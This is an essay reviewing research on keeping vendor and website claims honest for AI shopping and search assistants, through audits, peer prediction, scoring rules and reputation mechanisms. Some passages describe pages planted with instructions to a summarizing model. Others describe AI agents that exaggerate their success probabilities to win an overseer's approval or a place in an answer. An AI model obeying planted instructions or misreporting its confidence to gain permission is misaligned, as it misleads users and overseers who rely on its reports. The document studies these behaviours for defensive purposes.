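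To find the best balance, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti suppose that the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the loss, Δ, and equals *κ*Δ²/2. The best loss is then

Δ = √[2(*qα* + *c*)/(*κqα*)],

where *q* is the share of honest vendors, *α* is the rate of false accusations relative to the detection rate, and *c* is the cost of auditing. With *q* at 0.4, *α* at 0.1, *c* at 0.04 and *κ* at 1, it comes to 2. The rent isn't in the formula. If lying becomes more tempting, as it does when a language model makes it free, the developer should check more often and leave the penalty alone.

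### What an assistant can check and what it can take away

An assistant checks a claim by getting an answer from a source the vendor doesn't control. It could ask a certificate's issuer, look up the company in a public register, contact a charity the vendor names as a customer, or open a trial account to see whether the software produces a donation receipt.

Deterrence depends on the share of lies the assistant detects rather than the share of claims it checks. If checks miss half of the false claims they examine, an assistant that needs to detect 30% of lies has to check 60% of claims. If it needs to detect 60% of lies, even checking every claim isn't enough. Improving the checks may therefore help more than adding new ones.

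Like Townsend's lender, the assistant can save effort by checking only where a lie would be profitable. A vendor's false claim does the treasurer no harm if the vendor still misses the shortlist. Suppose the assistant compares ten vendors, each with one decisive claim, and recommends three. Checking 30% of the claims takes about three checks per answer if it covers all ten vendors, but only about one if it covers just the three recommended. The assistant can also store each result and reuse it for other charities until the vendor changes its product or its page.

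Penalties are a bigger problem because, on the open web, an assistant has no contract with the vendors it recommends and so can't fine them. It can leave a lying vendor out of the current answer, but then the vendor loses only that recommendation. It can also leave the vendor out of later answers, discount the other claims on its page, or tell the user which claim was false. How much these penalties hurt depends on how much business the vendor expects from the assistant under the same name.

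A product feed gives the developer more power because sellers must apply to join. OpenAI could remove a seller that lied, or require a deposit that the seller forfeits if caught lying. In the example where a caught party loses only the prize, a deposit worth as much as the prize would cut the required detection rate from 60% to 30%. A deposit would also keep out some good vendors that are short of cash, just as a long guarantee does.

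When a check wrongly flags an honest vendor, the vendor loses sales and the treasurer loses a good option, but the developer may never notice. The developer therefore has an incentive to check rarely and punish hard, which worries Ebrahimi and Franceschetti. Current models also make this kind of mistake. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rejected genuine software as fake or unsafe. An assistant that banned every vendor it judged to be fake would have turned those mistakes into lasting penalties.

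A developer could require a second, separate check before imposing any penalty. If each check wrongly fails 10% of honest vendors and the checks' errors are unrelated, only 1% of honest vendors will fail both. But if each check catches 90% of lies, both will catch only 81%. If the assistant can't find a certificate, it can give the claim no credit, but it should penalize the vendor only if the issuer says the certificate isn't the vendor's. Vendors would also need a way to appeal, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti leave out of their model.

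### Announcing the rate but not the questions

These results assume that parties know how likely they are to get caught. If the developer keeps the checking rate secret, vendors respond to their own guess, and those that guess too low will lie. So it makes sense to publish the rate, but not which claims the assistant will check, because vendors who knew that would be careful about those claims and careless about the rest.

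Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem in the testing of AI models, where the parties are the companies that build the models and their scores affect sales and investment. In the paper, companies really improve their models rather than lie about them, but only at what the test measures. An evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter, and publishes a fixed list of them, gives companies no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list there are circumstances in which the model that is best for the company isn't the best one for society.

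Suppose the evaluator instead scores each model on one task, drawn at random from a private list. A company does best by preparing for every task it believes might be on the list, even tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The resulting shortfall in social value is at most 4*Bd*. Here *B* is the largest gap in score that any two models could have on one task, and *d* measures how far the company's beliefs are from the true importance of each task, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

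An assistant could use the same trick. A vendor that doesn't know whether the assistant can test its donation receipts may describe them honestly even if the assistant can't test them.

It won't work forever. A score based on one task is very noisy, so evaluators prefer to use several, and companies learn from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. If *k* tasks come to light in each of *t* rounds, the limit on the shortfall is 4*B* times

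*kt*/(*kt* + number of possible tasks).

With 400 possible tasks, that fraction reaches a half after 50 weeks if eight tasks are revealed each week, but only 11% if one is.

The remedy is to keep changing the list, using complaints from users and reviews of what the tests leave out. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a large set of test questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator only tasks that used four of them. When the evaluator never updated its tasks, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when more tasks were revealed in each round. With updates, the shortfall rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, and they say many public benchmarks work this way.

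An assistant can do the equivalent of an update by adding a check whenever users report that a recommended product didn't do what its page promised. Unlike the AI companies in the model, vendors who work out that the assistant never tests payroll can lie about payroll as well as neglect it.

### Lies that leave no evidence

Checking every claim would still miss some lies. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes one involving companies that sell access to language models. To get a more reliable answer, a model can attempt a question several times and return the most common result. The customer pays for each attempt, so the company promises to stop as soon as one answer is clearly ahead, and it shows the customer every attempt.

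Suppose the rule is to stop when any answer has come up twice. The model answers 42 twice in a row, so an honest company stops and charges for two attempts. A dishonest company gets two more answers, 17 and 35, and reports the sequence as 42, 17, 35, 42. Every answer is genuine and the list obeys the rule, but the customer pays for four attempts instead of two.

An auditor could look for lists that are more typical of a dishonest company than an honest one. Qiu and colleagues consider the most powerful statistical test of this kind that wrongly flags an honest company at most 10% of the time. A dishonest company can run the same test on its own list and stop adding attempts just before the list would fail. In their experiments with competition mathematics problems, such a company could usually add only a few attempts, but on some questions it could add hundreds or thousands.

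The probability of detection in the deterrence condition is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter lying. The same is true of any figure that only the vendor can see, such as its average time to answer a support request, if the assistant checks only whether the number looks plausible.

A cheating company is easier to catch if the auditor can combine evidence from many questions. If each list is twice as likely to have come from a cheat as from an honest company, one list proves little, but four together are 16 times as likely to have come from a cheat, which is above the test's threshold of 10. A company that knows this has to cheat less often or by smaller amounts. Qiu and colleagues also suggest technical proof that the company ran the computation as promised, although that may be difficult or impossible when the model is secret. An assistant could check a vendor's private support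 figures by asking the charities that waited for a reply.

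## Can other sources stand in for checking?

Contacting a vendor's customers takes time. An assistant could instead compare reviews, forum threads and articles already on the web that people other than the vendor seem to have written, and trust the claims that appear in most of them.

How well other pages can stand in for checking depends on where they got their information. Suppose five pages each say whether a product issues valid donation receipts, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of the pages copied the fifth, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single page. Manufacturing agreement exploits this, and it was among the most effective manipulations in Chen and colleagues' *SearchGEO* tests.

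A majority vote can also reward sources that know nothing. When most claims on a subject are true, a source that agrees with everything will side with the majority more often than a careful source that makes occasional mistakes.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Organizations that pay people to label images or grade essays often have no answer key. Paying for agreement alone would reward raters who mark every image "clean" without looking, because they agree perfectly. *Peer prediction* is a family of scoring rules that reward a source for how informatively it agrees with other sources when the truth is unknown.

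In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013), each person judges several items. The rule rewards two people for giving the same answer on the same item, then subtracts how often their answers match on different items, because those matches reflect only general habits, such as a tendency to say yes.

Suppose half the claims in a set about accounting software are true, and two honest sources each support 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The difference between these rates, 0.6, is each source's *informativeness*. On any one claim, the two sources agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On two different claims, their answers match half the time. The score is therefore 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A source that affirms everything matches an honest one half the time in both comparisons, so its score is 0.

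The subtraction matters more when most of the claims are true:

| Source, compared with an honest one | Plain agreement, 50% of claims true | Score | Plain agreement, 90% of claims true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68% | 0.18 | 68% | 0.065 |
| Affirms everything | 50% | 0 | 74% | 0 |

With 90% of the claims true, plain agreement favors the source that affirms everything, while the adjusted score still favors the honest one.

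In general, if a share *p* of the claims is true, the expected score for a pair of sources is

2*p*(1 − *p*) × *α*₁*α*₂ × *η*₁*η*₂,

where *α* is a source's coverage, meaning the share of claims on which it takes a position, and *η* is its informativeness. In the example, *p* is 0.5, coverage is complete and both sources have an *η* of 0.6, which gives 0.18. If each source addressed only half of the claims, the score would fall to 0.045.

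Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Their rule handles yes-or-no questions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to questions with more possible answers.

### Scoring web pages

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply peer prediction to AI search. They call their method Truthful Text Summarization, or TTS. If the treasurer asked about accounting software, it would work as follows:

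1. The system retrieves a set of pages and splits them at random into two groups. A language model summarizes the second group and breaks the summary into single claims, such as "the basic plan includes donation receipts".
2. A model records whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
3. Each page in the first group gets a score based on the agreement rule, averaged over the claims and the other pages. The system scores the second group in the same way, using claims from the first.
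4. The system drops every page that scores below a threshold, which was 0.06 in the main experiments.
5. A model writes a new summary from the remaining pages.

Because the claims come from the other group, a page's author can't choose which questions the system uses to judge the page. The system rewards authors with a place in the summary rather than money.

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on more than 1,000 questions from each of two collections. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, and ClashEval covers six subjects, including news and drugs. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pages from a known answer. Four were faithful paraphrases, one was a short correct answer, one was a plausible falsehood, and one combined a falsehood with instructions to the summarizing model. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then ran each method:

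| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize all the pages | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Tell the model to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Count support for each claim and keep those with a majority | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These are large gains, but the test favored TTS. Five of the seven pages were correct, and four of those restated the same reference text, so they agreed almost by design. If those four had restated the falsehood instead, the same scores would probably have favored them. Part of the improvement came from removing a page with planted instructions. The small model seems to have been vulnerable to such instructions, which most of the newer models in Chen and colleagues' tests ignored.

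TTS also tended to drop an honest page because it was short. On Natural Questions, the faithful paraphrases averaged about 0.107, while the short correct page averaged 0.039, below the threshold. A small vendor's short, accurate page could be dropped for the same reason.

Another test added four colluding pages that contradicted every claim and outnumbered the truthful ones. A scoring rule based on the majority gave the colluders the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the final answers were correct. TTS scored the colluders close to zero, and 74.2% of its answers were correct.

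Jiang and colleagues also tested TTS on 43 questions with mostly real web pages. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%, while telling the model to keep only majority claims lowered accuracy to 29.3%. However, TTS mainly identified the pages where the experimenters had added instructions, which scored 0.021 on average. The other false pages averaged 0.047, almost the same as the 0.049 average for the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages.

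TTS cost about $0.07 a query with seven pages. Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on only a sample of queries and using the scores to build a reputation for each source.

The scores may be too noisy to learn much about a source from a single query. Jiang and colleagues' formula guarantees a page with an expected score of 0.107 a 95% chance of passing the threshold only if the system judges it on about 6,000 claims. That is a worst-case figure, and the experiments separated most true pages from false ones with far fewer claims. But Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, found a similar problem in simulated and real data on students grading one another. Most published peer prediction rules measured individual graders' quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the rules that measured it best were easy to game.

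### Being included and being believed

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a source's payoff is the value of inclusion times the probability of inclusion, minus the cost of any research. The value is the same whatever the summary says, which is a reasonable assumption for an encyclopedia or a newspaper that wants readers. But a vendor wants the treasurer to believe particular things about its product, and gains little from a summary that cites its page on tax rules and recommends a rival.

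Peer prediction was not designed for sources that have a stake in the effect of their reports. Shnayder and colleagues say that its assumptions exclude, for example, a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers.

The difference gives a vendor room to lie. If a page reverses a share *φ* of its positions, its expected score is multiplied by 1 − 2*φ*. If an honest page would score 0.18, a vendor that lies on one claim in 20 can still expect 0.162. It could reverse a third of its positions before its expected score fell to 0.06. Jiang and colleagues' stronger guarantee of honesty explicitly excludes lies on a very small share of claims, because the system can't tell them from ordinary noise.

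They also offer a rule without a fixed threshold, in which the probability of inclusion rises steadily with the score. Every detectable lie then reduces the vendor's exposure. If the probability is proportional to the score, the lie on one claim in 20 reduces exposure by 10%. The vendor still gains if the lie makes the remaining exposure at least 12% more valuable, which a lie on a decisive claim about the product could easily do.

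A vendor can avoid even that penalty by lying about something no other page mentions. Suppose its page explains the accounting rules for charities accurately, then falsely adds that 98% of its charity customers renew. The system judges the page using claims from other pages, which don't include the renewal rate. When the system uses the renewal claim to judge other pages, they neither support nor contradict it, so it adds nothing to their scores. The vendor's page passes because its explanation is accurate, and the model may then include the 98% figure in the summary.

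Jiang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a source can contribute something new without losing points, and for an encyclopedia it is one. But the claims that win sales are mostly about the vendor itself, and often no one else has written about them. To avoid accepting such claims without support, the assistant would have to consider each one separately and accept a vendor's statement about itself only if a suitable outside source supports it.

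### Reporters with something to gain

Outside sources can also have a stake in the answer. A reseller earns a commission, a reviewer may have received a discount, and a rival gains when the vendor loses.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study how much such interests can distort a decision. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a major storm is, then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies. The city later sees whether the storm happens, so it can pay the experts for accuracy. Even so, they prove that no finite budget can guarantee a decision free of manipulation. If the city's spending depends on the average forecast, the largest distortion is roughly proportional to

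(*γ*/*β*) × (*ℓ*²/*n*).

Here *γ* is the experts' total stake in the decision, *β* is the budget for paying them, *ℓ* is how strongly spending responds to the forecasts, and *n* is the number of experts. Doubling *ℓ* quadruples the distortion. Doubling the number of experts halves it only if the new ones have no stake. If they have the same stake as the others, *γ* doubles too, and the distortion stays the same.

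An assistant is in a weaker position than the city because it often never learns how a purchase turned out and usually has no budget to reward accurate websites. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer prediction model that handles interests from outside the scoring system.

The results on bribery are more encouraging. If the experts have no stake of their own and a company has to bribe them, a large enough reward for accuracy can make bribery unprofitable. Similarly, a vendor would have to pay a lot to bribe a reviewer who earns a good living from being reliable.

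Rivals' reports about one another need a different remedy. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys contests in which the competitors judge one another. In the studies it reviews, employees competing for a promotion gave their coworkers lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favored friends and family. One remedy is an *impartial* rule, under which competitors can't change their own chances of winning by what they report.

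Suppose an assistant has to recommend four of twenty vendors. It could split them at random into two groups of ten, recommend two from each, and use what a vendor writes about a rival only when the two are in different groups. No vendor could then improve its own chances by criticizing a rival. But if three of the four best vendors fell into the same group, one of them would lose its place. The rule also wouldn't stop a vendor from praising a partner in the other group.

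### One author, several pages

A party that can't persuade outside sources can write its own. The subtraction in peer prediction catches colluders who give the same answer to every claim, as in Jiang and colleagues' test, but not those who follow a shared script.

Suppose one vendor secretly writes four of seven pages. The four always agree with one another, supporting some claims and contradicting others, but their positions have nothing to do with the truth. The other three pages are honest, with an informativeness of 0.6, and half the claims are true. Two of the vendor's pages agree on every shared claim but match only half the time on different claims, so the score for that pair is 0.5. Averaged over the six other pages, the results are:

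| Page | Score with the vendor's pages | Score with honest pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's page | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest page | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The vendor's pages score four times as high as the honest ones, but they violate the assumption that sources' errors are unrelated once the truth is known. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicate pages violate this assumption and suggest removing duplicates before scoring.

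*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a condition under which honesty remains the best policy when some participants are hostile. The ratio of honest to hostile participants must exceed the best achievable informativeness divided by the honest participants' informativeness. If those values are 0.8 and 0.6, fewer than 43% of participants can be hostile. On the web, one vendor can exceed any such limit by publishing more pages.

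Sources can agree without making a deal. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students grading essays could all grade by length, which takes no effort to observe, and so agree more often than chance without reading the essays. Reviewers of accounting software could likewise all rely on the vendor's feature list. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no rule for rewarding sources can guarantee that honesty earns everyone the most if the rule uses only their reports and has to work without knowing how their information is related.

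They then consider a teaching assistant who can grade a few of the essays reliably. The simplest scheme compares the grade a student gives an essay with the teaching assistant's grade when there is one, and otherwise gives the student a flat reward. This scheme has stronger guarantees than combining the same checks with peer prediction, and it needs fewer checks than the combination does under every suitable peer prediction rule they examined. So where an AI assistant can check some claims directly, random audits will do more to keep sources honest than a more elaborate agreement score.

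### Counting origins instead of pages

An assistant that relies on corroboration needs sources that are independent, informed and without a stake in the answer. It can estimate each of these qualities, but only imperfectly.

Independence is partly a matter of counting. If every pair of sources has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* reports is only as accurate as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

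independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 16 reports are worth 1.9, and no number of further reports can bring the total above 2. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured the cost of ignoring this in simulations where 16 reports came from one piece of evidence. A method that treated them as independent gave a range that contained the truth 40% of the time. A method that tracked their origin managed 86%.

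Ordinary news contains many copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of matched pairs, the most common causes were news agency stories, shared ownership and syndication, and a few pairs reproduced the same press release. These arrangements are mostly innocent, but because of them two articles can amount to one source.

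Metales and colleagues then gave language models false claims about invented people. When the models were given three identical reports from different outlets instead of one, phi4 accepted 90% of the claims, up from 21%, and the even smaller Llama 3.2 accepted 71%, up from 6%. A note saying that the three reports were one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note, so some models can use information about where reports come from if the assistant supplies it.

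Models can also give too much weight to reworded copies. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one argument changed a Gemini model's answer 75.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for documents with different arguments. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that telling models to consider credibility and repetition weakened their bias toward repeated claims but did not remove it.

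*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping the copies before the model reads them, which is more reliable. The assistant first has to find the groups. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded, whichever of three models did the rewording. A second test looked for names in the later article that were missing from the earlier one, on the theory that independent reporting usually adds some. It separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognized only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a common source.

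Using both tests and showing the model one report per group still helped a great deal. In a trial using real articles with inserted claims, the share of false claims phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. When the rewrites also contained invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. Outlets that coordinate on a lie without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

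An assistant could look for other signs of a common origin, such as shared ownership, publication within a few days or the same unusual mistake. Independent authors often agree on the truth but seldom invent the same wrong price. Language models make a shared mistake weaker evidence of a common origin, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same errors, especially models from the same developer. Two unconnected publishers may therefore repeat the same falsehood if both used a model to write about a product, and their pages still shouldn't count as two sources.

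### Who knows, and who gains?

An independent source may be uninformed. The assistant can estimate how informed a source is by comparing its statements with claims the assistant has already confirmed or refuted. If a review site supports nine of ten true claims about accounting software and three of ten false ones, its informativeness is about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Twenty claims give only a rough estimate, and the result applies only to similar claims, since a site that reports prices accurately may never have tested the software's donation receipts.

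To judge whether a source has a stake, the assistant can look for commission links and sponsorship notices, and check company registers for common owners. These checks miss secret payments, so a clean result should raise the assistant's confidence only modestly. A statement is also more credible when it goes against the source's own interest. For example, a vendor that admits a rival's software handles donations better is more credible on that point than one that says the rival's software is worse.

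Sources that meet all three requirements are hard to find. A software product's maker, resellers and rivals know the most about it, but all have a stake. A general newspaper has no stake but may know only what the press release said. Customers who have used the product for a year usually know it well and gain nothing from its sales, so their ratings can supply evidence that other web pages often can't.

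## Can later results keep self-descriptions honest?

After a year, the charities that bought a vendor's software know whether its claims were true. An assistant that learns from their experience can use it to decide whether to recommend the vendor again, so a vendor that exaggerates now hurts its chances of being recommended later. The assistant still can't undo the purchases it has already recommended.

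### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the assistant asks each vendor how likely a charity like the treasurer's is to still be using the software in a year, then compares the answer with what happens. A *proper scoring rule* scores such forecasts so that forecasters expect the best score when they report exactly what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the charity stays and 0 if it leaves. Lower scores are better.

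A vendor that believes the chance is 60% can expect these scores:

- Reporting 0.6: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Reporting 0.9: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

Whatever a vendor believes, exaggerating adds the square of the exaggeration to its expected penalty, so exaggerating by 0.3 adds 0.09. A vendor that cared only about its score would therefore be honest.

But the vendor also wants the recommendation. If the assistant recommends only vendors that report at least 0.65, this vendor can qualify by adding 0.05 to its honest report, which worsens its expected score by just 0.0025. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that a heavier penalty never fully removes the incentive to exaggerate. Making the penalty a hundred times heavier reduces the largest profitable exaggeration only to a tenth of its previous size, and a vendor whose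 honest report is below the cut-off by less than that amount still gains by lying.

### Raising the bar for forecasts

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that the conflict is hard to avoid. They consider an AI agent that reports how likely its planned action is to succeed, earns a score for accuracy, and gets permission to act if its report is high enough. The approval rule that serves the overseer best always gives some agents a reason to misreport, unless permission is worth so much that almost any agent would lie for it.

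In their example, the overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success. Permission is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier score, so an agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get it. Every agent above 0.1 would pass a bar at 0.4, so the overseer sets the bar at 0.7 to approve exactly the agents it wants. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7, agents above 0.7 tell the truth, and agents below 0.4 don't claim 0.7 because the score penalty would outweigh the value of permission.

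This is the raised bar of strategic classification, where the Brier score sets the penalty for gaming. The developer can calculate that penalty exactly, and the right bar doesn't depend on how many of the agents are good. But the developer still has to know how much approval is worth to an agent. If it is worth more than 0.36, an agent just below 40% would gain even by claiming to be certain, so no bar would keep it out.

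Like any single raised threshold, it also excludes some good vendors that exaggerate less than others. Here, they exaggerate less because a recommendation is worth less to them.

The bar selects the right agents but makes their reports misleading. If a vendor claims a 70% chance and the assistant repeats that figure to the treasurer, the product's actual chance might be 40%.

### Charging for a place

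The developer could instead remove the reason to lie. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their model, every rule under which agents report honestly amounts to a proper score minus the value of approval.

Zhou and colleagues build a charge of this kind into *audited pivot scoring*. In their setting, several AI agents compete for a few places in an answer, and each reports the chance that its contribution is relevant. The platform selects the highest reports, then settles four amounts with each agent:

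1. The agent pays back whatever selection was worth to it.
2. It receives a payment if the platform selected its contribution and the contribution proves relevant.
3. It pays for the value the other agents lose because it took a place, which the platform calculates from their reports.
4. It receives a payment for accuracy, based on its Brier score.

Suppose there is one place, a rival reports 60%, and an agent believes its own chance is 50%. If the agent reports 70% to take the place, it gains 0.5 on average for relevance, loses 0.6 for displacing the rival, and loses 0.04 on its Brier score, so the lie leaves it 0.14 worse off. An agent that really had a 70% chance would gain 0.1 by taking the place. The relevance reward and the displacement penalty make an agent want the place only when it is the better choice, and the Brier score gives it a reason to report the exact number.

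The platform can check relevance for a random sample of contributions and scale up the payments to compensate. This keeps an agent's average reward the same but makes individual payments vary more. When the platform checked 10% of contributions, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking.

Zhou and colleagues tested how often agents with honest reports below the cut-off would exaggerate enough to cross it. In one test, they constructed 50 cases with the cut-off very close to the agent's honest report, and a program chose whichever report paid best. In the others, language models made the choice on 200 search queries, with six agents competing for two places:

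| What the agent gains from its report | Program, 50 constructed cases | Language models | Language models shown the payoff of each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 100% | 95.8% | – |
| Selection and a Brier score | 28% | 51.6% | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the value of selection paid back | – | – | 2.1% |
| All four amounts | 0% | – | 0.8% |

The theorem predicts the 0% result for an agent that calculates perfectly, so the language model results are more useful evidence. Under the Brier score alone, the models seem to have been more likely to exaggerate when they saw the payoffs, presumably because they could see that exaggerating raised their own. Paying back the value of selection removed nearly all the exaggeration, even without the second and third amounts. Those two help mainly when agents calculate badly. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, the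 full mechanism reduced the share of reports that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

All of this assumes that the platform knows what selection is worth to each agent and can collect that amount. When its estimate was off by 5%, the full mechanism produced the same selection as honest reports on only 46.5% of queries, down from 100%. The version without the second and third amounts did so on about 15%. A software vendor's profit from a sale is private, so an assistant's estimate would often be off by more than 5%. The platform must also be able to check contributions it did not select. A platform can read a document it didn't use, but an assistant can't observe whether a charity would have kept software the charity never bought.

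### A market that learns from its own answers

An assistant that can't charge vendors can still use past results to guide its next choice. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, using a simulated market called *WildRegistry* in which each of 100 websites writes its own short profile. The assistant reads the profiles and chooses a few sites to query before seeing any of their documents. It then writes an answer and cites the documents it used.

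The requests came from a log of real search traffic, replayed in order over 60 active days. Ten of the sites could rewrite their profiles after each day, using only the record of their own results, while the other 90 never changed theirs. No site's documents changed, so rewriting a profile did not improve the service it described.

The ten sites increased their share of citations, weighted by position in the answer, from 5.11% to 7.60%, a 48.6% rise. The quality of the assistant's selections fell from 51.91 to 50.66, on a scale where 100 means the best possible choice of sites. The decline came mostly from requests for which none of the ten sites had anything relevant.

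Sites kept unsupported claims that won them selections, even when the assistant then found nothing worth citing. The profiles hardly changed over the last 20 days, so the market had settled at this worse outcome.

The loss of quality was small and did not appear in every test. In two repeat runs, selection quality was 0.40 and 1.15 points lower than with fixed profiles. When a Qwen model replaced DeepSeek V4-Flash, rewriting did not lower it. In a separate 30-day test of rewriting methods, only the sites that learned from their own results gained much exposure. Keyword stuffing and smoother prose barely changed the ten sites' exposure, and appeals to authority reduced it.

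### Credit and Withhold

Guo and colleagues' remedy, *Delivery-Evidence Credit*, uses the platform's record of which sites the assistant selected and which ones it cited. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. The platform finds similar earlier requests in its records.
2. If an answer to one of them cited a site, and the title of the cited document suggests that it would help with the new request too, the platform attaches a note to the site's profile. The note gives the earlier request and the titles cited. This step is called Credit.
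3. The assistant reads the profiles and notes, and selects sites.
4. The platform drops a selected site if the site has changed its profile since registering, the assistant has selected it at least twice for similar requests, and none of those answers cited it. This step is called Withhold.
5. The platform fills at most one of the freed places, with the next candidate that has a past citation.

One request was about the history of golf resorts and golf tourism in Spain. Academia.edu had added a line to its profile recommending itself for topics "involving research, sustainability", and the assistant selected it. But the assistant had selected the site for similar requests before without citing it, so Withhold dropped it. The Guardian took its place because an earlier answer about Spanish golf courses had cited one of its articles. The selection score rose from 75.73 to 81.91.

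Over the 60 days, the two steps had these effects:

| Arrangement | Selection quality | Share of citations going to the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.91 | 5.11% |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.66 | 7.60% |
| Ten sites rewrite, Withhold only | 50.87 | 7.14% |
| Ten sites rewrite, Credit only | 52.06 | 6.36% |
| Ten sites rewrite, both steps | 52.80 | 7.34% |

Withhold does little alone because it can remove a poor choice but gives the assistant no notes for choosing a better one. With both steps, quality was higher than if nobody had rewritten anything, but the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure.

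The profiles also became more honest. At the end of the run, the share of unsupported claims in them was 43.8% lower than without the mechanism. The sites were still optimizing for exposure, and each learned only from its own results. But unsupported claims now led to fewer selections, and because the profiles were short, claims that had led to citations replaced them. When Guo and colleagues removed the notes and gave the assistant only the profiles, its choices were 2.47 points better with the profiles written under the mechanism.

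Guo and colleagues also tested a simple reputation score. They used a standard formula to turn the same history into one number per site, then reordered the sites by that number. Selection quality fell 2.24 points below its level with rewriting and no remedy. The notes may have worked better because they show what a site supplied, which lets the assistant judge whether the site fits the new request. A site could earn a high score from documents that are irrelevant to that request.

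### What counts as delivery

In this experiment, a site "delivers" when the assistant cites it. The same model selected the sites and wrote the answers, so a site's credit depended on whether that model cited it, not on whether its documents were true. Germain's invented hot-dog ranking would have earned credit from any answer that cited it.

GPT-4o graded the relevance of the documents separately, so the gains in selection quality are not just the result of one model grading its own selections. But relevance is different from accuracy, and another model's average rating of the finished answers' correctness rose only from 4.554 to 4.571.

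Sites could also try to get cited by rewriting their documents. When Guo and colleagues allowed this in a 30-day test, the ten sites' exposure rose by a further third. The mechanism still raised selection quality from 50.94 to 51.97, compared with 51.42 for an extended version of Xu and colleagues' VCR. For accounting software, a developer would need a measure that is harder to influence through wording, such as whether the charities that followed a recommendation kept the product.

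Withhold also has a gap. It applies only to sites that have changed their profiles, so it exempts a vendor that exaggerates in its first profile and never edits it. Credit needs relevant history. Only about 28% of the requests in the full log had a similar earlier request that some site had answered successfully, so a treasurer with an unusual question might find that no vendor has a useful record.

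### Newcomers and replaceable names

A new vendor has no record, so if assistants treat new vendors well, a vendor with a bad record can return as a new one. *WildRegistry* had the same 100 sites throughout, so it did not test this.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) model the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. People meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

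If names are permanent and people stay long enough, everyone can cooperate, because a cheater's partner in the next round punishes them. If a new name is free, the cheater returns as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious member or one typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established members until they have built a good record. This discourages people from changing names, because they would have to start again. Friedman and Resnick prove that when a few people are malicious or make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. Letting people change their names therefore means treating honest newcomers with some distrust.

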